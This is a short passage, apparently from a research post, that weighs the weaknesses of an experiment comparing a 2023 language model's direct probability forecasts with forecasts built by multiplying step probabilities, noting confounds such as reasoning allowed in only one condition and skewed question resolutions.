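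This is some evidence against the claim that multiplying always makes forecasts worse, but it has weaknesses. The direct version told the model to give only a number, while the multiplication version let it reason first, so the reasoning may have helped more than the multiplication. niplav thought it slightly more likely than not that telling the model to think step by step would do better still. If most of the questions resolved as "no", a method that pushes probabilities down would have scored well for that reason alone. The test used one model from 2023 on questions that resolved fairly soon, which are very different from a question about catastrophe by 2070.
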